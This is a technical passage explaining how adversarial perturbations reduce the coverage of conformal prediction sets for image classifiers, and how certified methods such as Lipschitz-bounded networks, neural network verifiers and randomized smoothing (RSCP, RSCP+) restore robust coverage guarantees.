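Coverage loss and accuracy loss can't be inferred from each other. The ordinary networks lost almost equal amounts of both, but the noise-trained networks lost three to four times as much accuracy as coverage. A weak perturbation changes the top label only if the two leading labels are nearly tied, and it removes the true label from the prediction set only if that label's score is just below the threshold. For the noise-trained networks, more images were evidently near a tie than near the threshold.

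Larger sets can also include the true label when the network ranks a wrong one first. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary ResNet ranked the true label first for 12.2% of attacked images, but the set contained it for 29.2%. So for at least 17% of attacked images, the set contained the true label even though the network ranked a wrong one first.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the VGG network still ranked the true label first for 54.96% of the attacked images, but coverage was only about 30%. So for at least about a quarter of the attacked images, the true label ranked first but was outside the prediction set. With HPS, a set that excludes the top-ranked label is empty. The network was right on 93.1% of clean images, above the 90% coverage target, so calibration set a threshold strict enough to reject some correct top labels even without an attack. The attack caused many more of them to be rejected.

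Accuracy under attack predicted coverage poorly across architectures. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 23.12% for VGG, 12.19% for ResNet and 4.29% for DenseNet, but all three had similar coverage.

### Would a user notice?

A user who does not know the true labels cannot see coverage fall, and the size of the prediction sets may not reveal it either. Gendler and colleagues found that average set sizes were similar on clean and attacked images, for both standard and noise-averaged scores.

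For example, suppose an attack on the cat photograph swaps the probabilities of cat and dog, so that dog has 0.70 and cat 0.25. The set changes from {cat} to {dog}, but it still has one label, and the classifier looks as confident as before. The attack has raised the score of the true label, cat, and lowered the score of dog, so dog replaces cat in the set.

Empty sets would be a better warning sign in some cases. If a quarter of the sets in a large batch are empty, as must have happened with the attacked VGG network, a user who counts them will notice. A single empty set is weak evidence, because that network must also have returned one for at least 3% of clean images. And if an attack pushes a wrong label's score below the threshold, that label enters the set, so the set isn't empty.

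Set size also depends on how the network was trained. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports average sets of 8.4 labels for one training method and 73.7 for another on clean CIFAR-100 images, both with coverage close to 90%. A user would therefore need to know a network's usual set size before interpreting a change.

Gendler and colleagues suggest running a separate detector for attacked images and using enlarged prediction sets only for the images it flags. This would keep most sets small. But the uncorrected threshold would apply to any attacked image the detector missed, so coverage would depend on how reliably it catches attacks.

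### What a stronger attack could do

Each measurement above shows what one attack achieved. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, make this explicit by defining coverage for a given attack h:

coverage under h = P(Y ∈ C(h(X, r))),

where h(X, r) is the point in the ball of radius r that the attack picks for the clean image X, Y is the true label and C is the prediction set. Worst-case coverage is stricter. It counts an image only if the set contains the true label at every point in the ball. Any image that passes this test also survives h, so

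worst-case coverage ≤ coverage under h

for every attack h. A measured figure is therefore an upper limit on worst-case coverage, apart from sampling error. A lower limit takes a proof, and such proven floors exist for some scores.

The distinction hardly matters in practice for standard conformal prediction, because 27% coverage is already far too low. It matters more for the noise-averaged scores, because a user might well accept 87% coverage instead of 90%, but not if a better attack could lower it to 70%.

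The choice of attack affects the result. A score's slope at the original image is a poor guide to how its average over noisy copies will change, so Gendler and colleagues attacked the averaged scores with SmoothAdv, a version of PGD designed for averaged classifiers. Zargarbashi and colleagues also used SmoothAdv and found it stronger than ordinary PGD on noise-based scores, so testing those scores with ordinary PGD alone would overestimate their robustness. The single-step attack that Qian and Xing used is weaker still.

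The loss of coverage also depends on what the attack optimizes. PGD normally raises the loss on the true label, which works equally well as an attack on HPS. It can be less effective against APS when the true label stays ranked first. An attack that directly targeted the APS score might reduce coverage more at the same radius.

Massena and colleagues point out that several popular defences against adversarial attacks looked effective until someone tried a more sophisticated attack. Gendler and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Even when they trained a network against SmoothAdv itself, at the radius and noise level used in the test, coverage with averaged scores fell slightly short of 90%. They note that a different attack could lower it further. They also calculated a lower bound on coverage for their main noise-trained networks. The bound was slightly below the measured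 coverage, and they suggest that a better attack on the averaged score might bring coverage closer to it.

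## How does a bound on the score become a guarantee on coverage?

Guaranteeing coverage against every attack of limited size requires a proven bound on how far the score can move inside the perturbation ball. Given such a bound, the coverage guarantee can be restored with a proof of a few lines. Finding a bound small enough to be useful is harder. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still calls it a common strategy to score labels by their worst case over all permitted perturbations, so the argument below underlies most of the methods in use.

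### Robust coverage

Let X be a clean test image, Y its true label and B(X) the ball of radius r around X. The user receives X̃, which is some point of that ball and may be X itself. A prediction set C has robust coverage if

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α for every X̃ that always lies in B(X).

Massena and colleagues state the definition in this form. X̃ can be any random quantity inside the ball, so the attacker may choose it with full knowledge of the true label, the network's weights, the calibration images and the threshold. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski instead put the condition inside the probability:

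P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ in B(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The two versions are equivalent, although the second looks stricter. An attacker who knows everything picks a point where the set misses the true label whenever such a point exists, so the two probabilities are the same against that attacker.

Like the standard guarantee, this one is marginal.

### Lowering the scores of the test image

The first way to get robust coverage leaves calibration alone and changes how the user scores the received image. It needs a conservative score, which is any function s⁻ with

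s⁻(x, y) ≤ s(x′, y) for every x′ in B(x).

The user computes the threshold q from clean calibration images as usual, then includes every label y with s⁻(x̃, y) ≤ q.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has turned a clean image x into x̃. Since x̃ is within distance r of x, x is also within distance r of x̃. The clean image is therefore one of the points in the ball around the received image, and

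s⁻(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y).

If the standard conformal set for the clean image x includes label y, then s(x, y) ≤ q. The lower bound s⁻(x̃, y) is then also at most q, so the robust set for the received image x̃ includes y too. The robust set for x̃ therefore contains every label in the standard set for x. By the rank argument, the standard set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so the robust set does too.

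The user never sees the clean image and doesn't need to know whether an attack took place. How the attacker chose x̃ doesn't matter either, because the inequality holds at every point of the ball. However, the robust set must contain the standard set of every image that could have been the original, so it can be larger than the standard set.

The conservative score must be a proven lower bound on the scores in the ball, because a gradient search for the lowest score may stall above the true minimum. If the true minimum is 0.30 and the search stalls at 0.45, a threshold of 0.41 wrongly excludes the label.

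### Raising the scores of the calibration images

The second way moves the work to calibration. Let s⁺ be an upper bound on the score over the ball:

s⁺(x, y) ≥ s(x′, y) for every x′ in B(x).

The user computes the worst-case score s⁺(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for each calibration image with its true label and sets the threshold q⁺ to the k-th smallest of these scores, with the same k as before. Scores at test time need no bound, so the prediction set contains every label whose ordinary score s(x̃, y) is at most q⁺.

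An attacked test score is not exchangeable with clean calibration scores, so the proof compares worst cases with worst cases. Suppose first that s⁺ is the exact maximum over the ball. It is then a fixed function of the clean image and its label, so the n calibration maxima and the maximum for the clean test image, s⁺(X, Y), are exchangeable. The rank argument gives

P(s⁺(X, Y) ≤ q⁺) ≥ 1 − α.

The attacked score cannot exceed the maximum over the ball, so s(X̃, Y) ≤ s⁺(X, Y). Whenever the event in the formula occurs, the set therefore contains the true label, wherever in the ball the attacker moved the image. The quantity s⁺(X, Y) appears only in the proof, because computing it would require the clean image.

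In practice s⁺ is rarely the exact maximum. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that looser upper bounds can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can only add labels. The bounds therefore need not be equally tight for all images, so a user could stop a slow computation early on some calibration images and keep the guarantee, as long as every bound is valid.

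With 1,000 labels, the test-time version needs 1,000 bounds for every test image, whereas the calibration-time version needs one bound per calibration image, for the true label only. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, introduced the calibration-time version for their noise-based bounds partly for this reason. The test-time version is more flexible because the user can choose a different radius for each image, while the calibration-time version requires recalibrating for each new radius.

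### The cat photograph again

In the running example, the attacker can raise any score by at most M = 0.20, and the attacked photograph has HPS scores of 0.50 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.95 for fox. All three scores exceed the ordinary threshold of 0.41, so the prediction set is empty.

The calibration-time version adds 0.20 to each of the nine calibration scores, which gives 0.25, 0.28, 0.32, 0.35, 0.40, 0.46, 0.53, 0.61 and 0.92. The eighth smallest is q⁺ = 0.61. The test-time version keeps q = 0.41 and subtracts 0.20 from each test score, assuming the attacker can also lower scores by at most 0.20.

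| Label | Attacked score | At most 0.61? | Conservative score | At most 0.41? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | yes | 0.30 | yes |
| dog | 0.55 | yes | 0.35 | yes |
| fox | 0.95 | no | 0.75 | no |

Either way the set is {cat, dog}, which contains the true label. The clean photograph, with scores of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, still gets {cat}.

Raising the threshold by 0.20 also reverses the earlier drop in coverage from eight cases in ten to five. The three lost cases (clean scores of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.33) are covered again, so coverage under attack returns to eight in ten. Without an attack, coverage is nine in ten, because the higher threshold also admits the clean score of 0.41.

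This excess is typical. When scores don't tie, standard conformal prediction has both a lower and an upper limit on coverage, but robust conformal prediction has only the lower one. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that the upper limit relies on exchangeability, which the attacked images lose when an attacker alters each one differently.

### What the attacker may and may not do

Neither proof relies on secrecy. The attacker may know the model, the threshold and the calibration data, and may design the attack against the enlarged sets.

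Both proofs require the calibration images to be clean and correctly labelled, and the clean test image to be exchangeable with them. The attacker may therefore alter the test image but not choose which image is submitted. Someone who submits only photographs of an unusual cat breed that the classifier handles badly can lower coverage without changing a pixel. Moving to a different camera or hospital can also lower coverage without any attacker, and enlarging the prediction sets to allow for small perturbations gives no guarantee against such a shift.

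The guarantee also assumes that the attacker stays within a radius r, which the user picks in advance, and it does not apply to larger perturbations. Choosing a larger r makes the prediction sets larger for every image, attacked or not.

Robust coverage limits only how often the set misses the true label under attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues list among their limitations that an attacker may have another goal, such as making the sets larger. The attack on the cat photograph failed to remove cat from the robust set, but it added dog, which leaves a user who needs a single answer worse off than before.

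### Attacks that don't reverse

The test-time proof used the fact that if x̃ is in the ball around x, then x is in the ball around x̃. Any ball defined by a norm has this symmetry, but other limits on the attacker may not.

Suppose each input is a document, represented as a list of ones and zeros marking which words it contains, and the attacker may delete up to two words but add none. The user who receives an attacked document needs to consider the possible originals, which are the received document with up to two words added. Taking the lowest score over documents with up to two further deletions might leave out the original.

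Zargarbashi and Bojchevski define an inverse ball B⁻¹(x̃), the smallest ball around the received input that always contains the clean one. If the attacker may add up to a ones and delete up to d ones, the inverse ball allows up to d additions and a deletions. The conservative score must be a lower bound on the score over B⁻¹(x̃), and the rest of the test-time proof is unchanged. The calibration-time version uses the original ball B because it starts from clean images and bounds what the attacker could do to them.

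### Choosing a score the attacker cannot move

The remaining step is to find the bound M. In the ideal case, M = 0, the attacker cannot change the score, and standard conformal prediction keeps its guarantee without enlarging the prediction sets. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) pursues this idea for network intrusion detection, where an attacker controls only some features of the traffic. Computing the score from a representation that the attack leaves unchanged gives an exact guarantee. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods, which keep the representation fixed and bound how far the attacker can shift the score.

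A score that no perturbation can change is useless for image classification when the perturbations form a norm ball of radius r in pixel space. Any image can be turned into any other through a series of steps of length at most r, so such a score would be the same for every image and could not distinguish between classes. Image classifiers instead need a score that changes slowly as the image changes, with a proven bound on how fast it can change.

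### A bound from the network's Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues call their method lip-rcp. It builds the bound from two Lipschitz constants, one for the network and one for the score. Write f(x) for the network's raw outputs, one number per label, before any softmax. If f has Lipschitz constant L_n, and the function that turns these outputs into a score has Lipschitz constant L_s, then moving the image by a distance of at most r moves the outputs by at most L_n · r and the score by at most

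M = L_n · L_s · r.

The conservative score is s(x, y) − M, and the worst-case score is s(x, y) + M.

For an ordinary network, L_n is hard to bound tightly. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. But the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so the product can be far too large. For twenty layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about a million, which makes M useless at any realistic radius. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, and Massena and colleagues describe the available estimates as very loose.

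They therefore use networks whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction. Training expresses each weight matrix in a form that can never lengthen a vector, so the constant of the whole network is at most 1 however many layers it has. The layers should not shorten vectors much either, or the network's true constant could be far below this bound. Orthogonality constraints help because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. To avoid shrinkage in the activation functions, the ImageNet model in the paper replaces the usual ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a function that sorts values in pairs and so only reorders them. A standard residual network adds a layer's input to its output, which could double the constant. The model instead mixes the two in learned proportions that keep the constant from exceeding 1.

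After training, most Lipschitz-constrained designs can be stored as ordinary weights, so the network runs at the usual speed. But the constraint can lower accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network that Massena and colleagues used in a side experiment on CIFAR-10 reached 72.6% validation accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet in the 2022 attack experiments reached about 90%.

For the score they use a sigmoid:

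s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − b) / T), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here f(x)_y is the output for label y, and the user chooses the bias b and the temperature T. The sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4, at z = 0, so dividing by T gives L_s = 1/(4T). For a 1-Lipschitz network, M = r/(4T).

Because M is the same for every image and label, the test-time and calibration-time versions are equivalent. Adding M to every calibration score raises the k-th smallest by exactly M, so the calibration-time rule is s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M. The test-time rule, s(x̃, y) − M ≤ q, is the same inequality. The user computes one enlarged threshold and then proceeds as in standard conformal prediction. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that the two versions of their noise-based method are also equivalent, although the size of the correction depends on the score. This is because raising a score to its upper bound and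 then taking the lower bound of the result returns the original score.

The formula for M assumes that the sigmoid is at its steepest everywhere, which is wasteful for scores near 0 or 1, where it is almost flat. Massena and colleagues also give a tighter bound at no extra cost. In a 1-Lipschitz network the output for label y can rise by at most r, and the score falls as the output rises, so

s⁻(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y + r − b) / T).

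With this bound, the result does not depend on T or b. Standard conformal prediction with the sigmoid score accepts the labels whose output is at least some value t, and the robust set accepts those whose output is at least t − r. The simpler bound can lower the cut-off much further. With r = 0.03, T = 0.1, b = 0 and a score threshold of q = 0.05, the standard cut-off is an output of 0.294. The tighter bound lowers it by 0.03, to 0.264. The simpler bound gives M = 0.075, which raises the score threshold to 0.125 and lowers the cut-off to 0.195, a drop more than three times as large. At high temperatures the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, and the difference between the bounds disappears.

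The usual softmax score does worse than the sigmoid score because it depends on all the outputs at once. The lower bound has to allow for the output of label y rising by r while every other output falls by r, even though no single perturbation may do all this. In one CIFAR-10 test at r = 0.03, robust sets averaged 2.38 labels with the softmax score and 1.72 with the sigmoid score, although the softmax sets had been slightly smaller in a separate test without robustness.

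Even with the tighter bound, lip-rcp uses a single Lipschitz constant for all of pixel space, so an image in a region where the outputs barely change gets the same correction as one where they change at the maximum rate. The method also rules out ordinary vision transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. The layers in the paper control the constant only in the ℓ2 norm, so they give only weak guarantees against ℓ∞ attacks.

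### A bound from a verifier

VRCP, the method of Jeary and colleagues, uses the network as it is and bounds its outputs with a neural network verifier. This program takes the network's weights and a ball of inputs, and computes lower and upper bounds on each output over the whole ball. A complete verifier finds the exact bounds but is very slow for all but small networks, while an incomplete one is faster and returns valid bounds that may be wider than necessary. VRCP works with either kind because both proofs allow loose bounds.

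The simplest incomplete method passes intervals through the network. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, hidden values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output equal to their sum. Each hidden value lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 2. But the output is |x|, which never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the hidden values as independent, when both depend on x and cannot be large together.

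CROWN, one of the two verifiers that Jeary and colleagues used, keeps track of this dependence by bounding each value between two linear functions of the input. Linear layers cause no difficulty, as a sum of linear functions is linear. A ReLU whose input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, is linear as well. The only difficulty is a ReLU whose input z may have either sign, say between l < 0 and u > 0. CROWN then bounds it from above by the straight line that joins its values at the two ends,

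ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and from below by a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. In the toy network, the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is exactly 1, so the linear method finds the true maximum that the interval method missed.

The slope of the lower line can be chosen freely, but a poor choice can loosen the bound. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with a lower line of slope 0 gives −x/2, and a line of slope 1 gives x/2. Both can be as low as −0.5, while a slope of 1/2 gives exactly 0. The other verifier in the experiments, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes. This takes longer, and Jeary and colleagues used it for their smaller CIFAR networks but used plain CROWN for Tiny ImageNet.

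After the last layer, each output lies between two linear functions of the image, and only at this point does the shape of the whole ball matter. Over a ball of radius r, a linear function with coefficients a₁, …, a_d can rise above its value at the centre by at most

- r × (|a₁| + … + |a_d|) in the ℓ∞ norm,
- r × √(a₁² + … + a_d²) in the ℓ2 norm,
- r × max |aᵢ| in the ℓ1 norm.

Switching norms therefore only requires changing the formula. The same formulas also give the ranges l and u for the hidden layers. VRCP was the first robust conformal method to give guarantees beyond the ℓ2 norm.

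With the HPS score, if the verifier proves that a label's probability stays between p_min and p_max over the ball, then its score stays between s⁻ = 1 − p_max and s⁺ = 1 − p_min. Suppose the proven upper limits on probability over the ball around the attacked cat photograph are 0.72 for cat, 0.62 for dog and 0.08 for fox. The conservative scores s⁻ are then 0.28, 0.38 and 0.92, and with q = 0.41 the prediction set is {cat, dog}. The upper limits add up to more than 1 because the labels need not reach them at the same point of the ball.

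VRCP-I (I for inference) applies the verifier to each test image in this way. VRCP-C applies it to the calibration images and uses the raised threshold q⁺. Here the two versions are not equivalent, because the verifier's limits depend on the image, not just its score. On the image benchmarks, VRCP-I gave slightly smaller prediction sets than VRCP-C, but it has to run the verifier on every test image, while VRCP-C runs it only once, before deployment.

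### Intervals for numerical predictions

Jeary and colleagues also extend robust coverage to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. Their starting point is conformalized quantile regression, in which a model gives two estimates for each input x: f_lo(x), which the true value y should rarely fall below, and f_hi(x), which it should rarely exceed. The nonconformity score is

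s(x, y) = max{f_lo(x) − y, y − f_hi(x)},

that is, how far y lies outside the interval, or a negative number if y lies inside. With the usual threshold q, the standard prediction set is the interval from f_lo(x) − q to f_hi(x) + q.

One cannot check every possible y separately, but there is no need to. VRCP-I asks the verifier for the smallest value that f_lo can take in the ball around the received input and the largest value that f_hi can take, and returns the interval

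[min f_lo − q, max f_hi + q].

The clean input lies in the ball, so this interval contains the standard interval for the clean input, and the test-time proof still applies. If a received input has estimates of 2.0 and 5.0 and the threshold is 0.3, the standard interval runs from 1.7 to 5.3. If the verifier gives a lower limit of 1.8 for the lower estimate and an upper limit of 5.4 for the upper one, the robust interval runs from 1.5 to 5.7. VRCP-C computes each worst-case calibration score from the opposite limits, the largest f_lo and the smallest f_hi.

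The researchers tested this on predicting the total reward of simulated agents moving around a plane, with a coverage target of 90%. In the task where attacks did the most damage, a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04 lowered the coverage of standard conformal prediction to 74.5%. VRCP-I covered 98.5% of the attacked cases, and VRCP-C covered 96.6%.

### Why verifier bounds become loose

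Coverage that far above the target suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary, and the image results show similar excess coverage. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.03 reduced standard coverage by only about two percentage points, to 87.8%, while VRCP-I covered 98.6% of the attacked images and VRCP-C covered 99.5%. The bounds themselves contribute to the excess, but part of it may reflect a PGD attack that was not the worst possible, and some would remain even with exact bounds because the attacker usually cannot do the maximum damage to every image.

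The bound loosens at each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, because two straight lines can't follow the ReLU's bend. The resulting gap between the lines widens the range of inputs to the next layer, so more ReLUs there have inputs of uncertain sign, and their gaps are larger. A larger radius or a deeper network makes this worse. The radii in the experiments were correspondingly small. The value of 0.03 is about a quarter of the radius in the 2022 CIFAR attacks, and the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 used 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

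Computing time also grows with the size of the network, and Massena and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly quadratically in the number of neurons and layers. They could not apply VRCP to ImageNet. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that on large networks complete verifiers would take too long and incomplete ones would return bounds too loose to use. They expect their method to improve as verifiers do, and note that adversarially trained networks are easier to verify, though they did not train theirs that way.

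Both lip-rcp and VRCP need access to the network's internals, either to constrain its layers during training or to read its weights afterwards. Someone who can only submit images to a classifier and see its outputs can use neither. The noise-based bounds that Gendler and colleagues introduced don't need this access, and they can be used in the same two proofs.

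## How does random noise limit what an attacker can do to any classifier's score?

The noise-averaged scores that held up better in the attack experiments change slowly as the image changes, however erratic the classifier is. Computing them requires only the ability to submit images to the classifier. This averaging is called randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) credit two earlier papers with the first robustness guarantees for the method and prove the first tight one. Because their guarantee assumes nothing about the network's architecture, they could apply it to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which was too large for the other certified defences of the time. They certified that the top label was correct for 49% of the test images and would stay correct under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5.

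Let v be Gaussian noise, with an independent normal value of mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each pixel value. For a base score s that always lies between 0 and 1, such as HPS or APS, the smoothed score is

s̄(x, y) = E[s(x + v, y)],

where E is the average over all possible draws of v.

### Two overlapping clouds

The noisy copies of a clean image x form a round cloud centred on x, and those of the attacked image x̃ form an identical cloud centred at most r away. The noise is much larger than the attack. For a CIFAR image and σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector has length 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14, which is more than 100 times the attack radius of 0.125. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial one.

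The two clouds differ only along the line from x to x̃. Along that line, each has a bell-shaped density with standard deviation σ, and the two peaks are at most r apart. With r/σ = 0.5, the two bell curves share at least 80% of their area. The shared part contributes equally to both averages. The remaining 20% of each cloud contributes somewhere between 0 and 0.20, because the score lies between 0 and 1. The two averages therefore differ by at most 0.20. In general,

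|s̄(x̃, y) − s̄(x, y)| ≤ 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

This bound could serve as M in the earlier proofs, but it is loose for averages near 0 or 1. If a score averages 0.01 over the clean cloud, it must be close to 0 almost everywhere in that cloud, including most of the overlap with the attacked cloud. Its average over the attacked cloud must therefore be far below the 0.21 that this bound allows. A tighter bound takes the clean average into account.

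### The worst-case score is a half-space

Suppose the score's average over the clean cloud is p. Which function with values between 0 and 1 and this same clean average has the highest average over the attacked cloud?

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this kind of problem as packing a knapsack. Setting the function to 1 in a small region of pixel space uses up some of the budget p, namely the probability that the clean cloud gives to the region. In return, it adds the attacked cloud's probability of that region to the attacked average. The best strategy is to fill the regions with the highest return per unit of cost until the budget runs out. With δ = x̃ − x, the return per unit of cost at a point z is the ratio of the two densities,

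exp(δ · (z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst-case function is therefore 1 on a half-space, the region beyond some flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and 0 before that boundary. Any other function with the same clean average p is below 1 somewhere beyond the boundary and above 0 somewhere before it. Shifting some of its value from before the boundary to beyond it would raise the attacked average while keeping the clean average at p.

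The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Let t be the position along the direction of the attack, measured from x in units of σ. For the clean cloud, t is a standard normal variable, so the half-space has probability p if its boundary is at t = −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An attack of full length r moves the centre of the cloud to t = r/σ, and the half-space then has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Since no other function does worse,

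s̄(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + r/σ).

The same argument applied to 1 − s gives a lower bound with a minus sign. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both bounds gives

|Φ⁻¹(s̄(x̃, y)) − Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y))| ≤ r/σ.

So after the transformation Φ⁻¹, the average score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the network.

Cohen and colleagues proved the bound for functions that are always 0 or 1, such as a classifier's vote for a label. Two other papers from 2019 extended it to any function between 0 and 1, as needed for conformal scores. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* replaces each value with a biased coin toss, so that a score of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The averages stay the same, so the result for 0 and 1 still applies. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues instead bound the gradient of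 the transformed average, and the half-space is again the worst case.

With r/σ = 0.5, the bound gives the following limits.

| Average score on the clean image | Highest possible average after the attack | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.076 |
| 0.20 | 0.366 | 0.166 |
| 0.41 | 0.607 | 0.197 |
| 0.80 | 0.910 | 0.110 |
| 0.95 | 0.984 | 0.034 |

These limits are the tightest possible given only the clean average, because the score function could itself be a half-space. The true rise is usually smaller, since a real network's score is not a half-space pointing in the direction of the attack. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses the bound as the starting point for a more general method.

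The bound applies to ℓ2 attacks, however. Covering an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.01 on a CIFAR image requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.55. With σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.41 would then have to rise to 0.977, and the prediction set would include nearly every label.

### RSCP

Gendler and colleagues combined this bound with conformal prediction in Randomly Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP), the first conformal method designed to withstand adversarial attacks.

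1. Choose a noise level σ and train the classifier on images with noise of that level added.
2. For each calibration image, make N noisy copies, compute the base score of the true label on each copy, and average the N scores. Apply Φ⁻¹ to the average.
3. Let q̃ be the k-th smallest of the transformed averages, with the usual k.
4. For the received image, make N new noisy copies and compute the transformed average for every label in the same way.
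5. Include each label whose transformed average is at most q̃ + r/σ.

The guarantee holds without step 1, but the sets then tend to be very large. The number of labels hardly affects the computing time, because one run of the network on a noisy copy gives the scores of all labels.

The correction in step 5 is the constant M = r/σ, so the general proof of robust coverage applies directly, provided the averages are exact. Since Φ⁻¹ preserves order, the user can also work with the untransformed averages and raise the threshold from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). For q = 0.41 and r/σ = 0.5, the steps are

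Φ⁻¹(0.41) = −0.228, −0.228 + 0.5 = 0.272, Φ(0.272) = 0.607.

Suppose the HPS scores in the cat example are noise averages, so the clean photograph has scores of 0.30 for cat, 0.75 for dog and 0.95 for fox. An attacker with r/σ = 0.5 can raise cat's score to at most 0.49, which is above the ordinary threshold of 0.41 but below the corrected one, so cat stays in the set. The attacker can also lower dog's score to as little as 0.57, which would bring dog into the set. Fox's score can fall only to 0.87, so fox stays out.

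### How much noise to add

The guarantee holds for any σ, so the choice of σ affects only the size of the sets. More noise reduces r/σ, which makes the correction smaller. But it also obscures the image, which makes it harder to distinguish the true label from the others. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2r worked well on all three image collections they tested, which is why r/σ is so often 0.5.

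Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, measured RSCP's average set size on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels, using the HPS score and r = 0.125. The table lists these sizes beside the accuracy Gendler and colleagues measured for ResNets trained and tested at the same noise levels.

| σ | r/σ | A threshold of 0.41 becomes | Accuracy with noise added | Average RSCP set size |
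|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 | 0.780 | 81.7% | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 75.2% | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.509 | 63.8% | 2.57 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.459 | 48.0% | 3.78 |

The correction shrinks from row to row, but the sets grow because the loss of accuracy has a larger effect. The sets are smallest at σ = r, though only slightly smaller than at σ = 2r.

Guarding against larger attacks still produces larger prediction sets when σ is kept at 2r. When Yan and colleagues doubled the radius from 0.125 to 0.25 and then to 0.5, doubling σ each time, the average set grew from 2.11 labels to 3.30 and then 5.76. The correction r/σ was the same in all three cases, so most of the growth must come from the extra noise.

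Cohen and colleagues point out that noise that destroys the content of a small image may leave a high-resolution version recognizable. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels reduces a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four.

### The error that RSCP's proof leaves out

The bound applies to the exact average s̄, which nobody can compute for a deep network. RSCP instead uses a Monte Carlo estimate, the average score over N noisy copies of the input. Yan and colleagues object that RSCP's proof ignores the error in this estimate.

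Suppose an attacker changes an image by the full amount allowed and raises the true label's exact average from 0.41 to 0.607. With 256 copies, the standard deviation of each estimate can be as large as 0.03, so the estimate might be 0.40 for the clean image and 0.63 for the attacked one. With q = 0.41 and a corrected threshold of 0.607, the standard set for the clean image would contain the true label, but the RSCP set for the attacked image would not. The proof of robust coverage requires the RSCP set to contain the true label whenever the standard set for the clean image does.

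Gendler and colleagues were aware of the gap and left a bound on the estimation error to future work. In their experiments, using more than 64 copies barely changed the coverage or the set size. Yan and colleagues found that RSCP's coverage with HPS stayed above the 90% target under a SmoothAdv attack, at 93.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.4% on CIFAR-100 and 94.1% on ImageNet. The error therefore probably has little practical effect, since an attacker who can't predict the noise can't choose the direction of the error. But these measurements cover only one attack and don't provide the proof that RSCP was meant to give.

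Randomized smoothing has a standard way to handle estimation error. Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and replaced the observed share of votes with a lower confidence limit, so each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This is harder in conformal prediction because the threshold depends on every calibration image. Yan and colleagues give an example with 10,000 calibration images, each with an error limit that holds with probability 0.999. All the limits hold at once with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

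### RSCP+

Their repair, RSCP+, avoids the need for error limits on the calibration images. It treats the estimate itself as the nonconformity score:

ŝ(x, y) = (s(x + v₁, y) + … + s(x + v_N, y))/N.

This score is random, like the APS score, and the rank argument still applies. If every image gets its own independent noise, the n calibration scores and the clean test score are exchangeable. Standard conformal prediction with ŝ therefore has exact coverage guarantees on clean images for any N, even N = 1, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also note.

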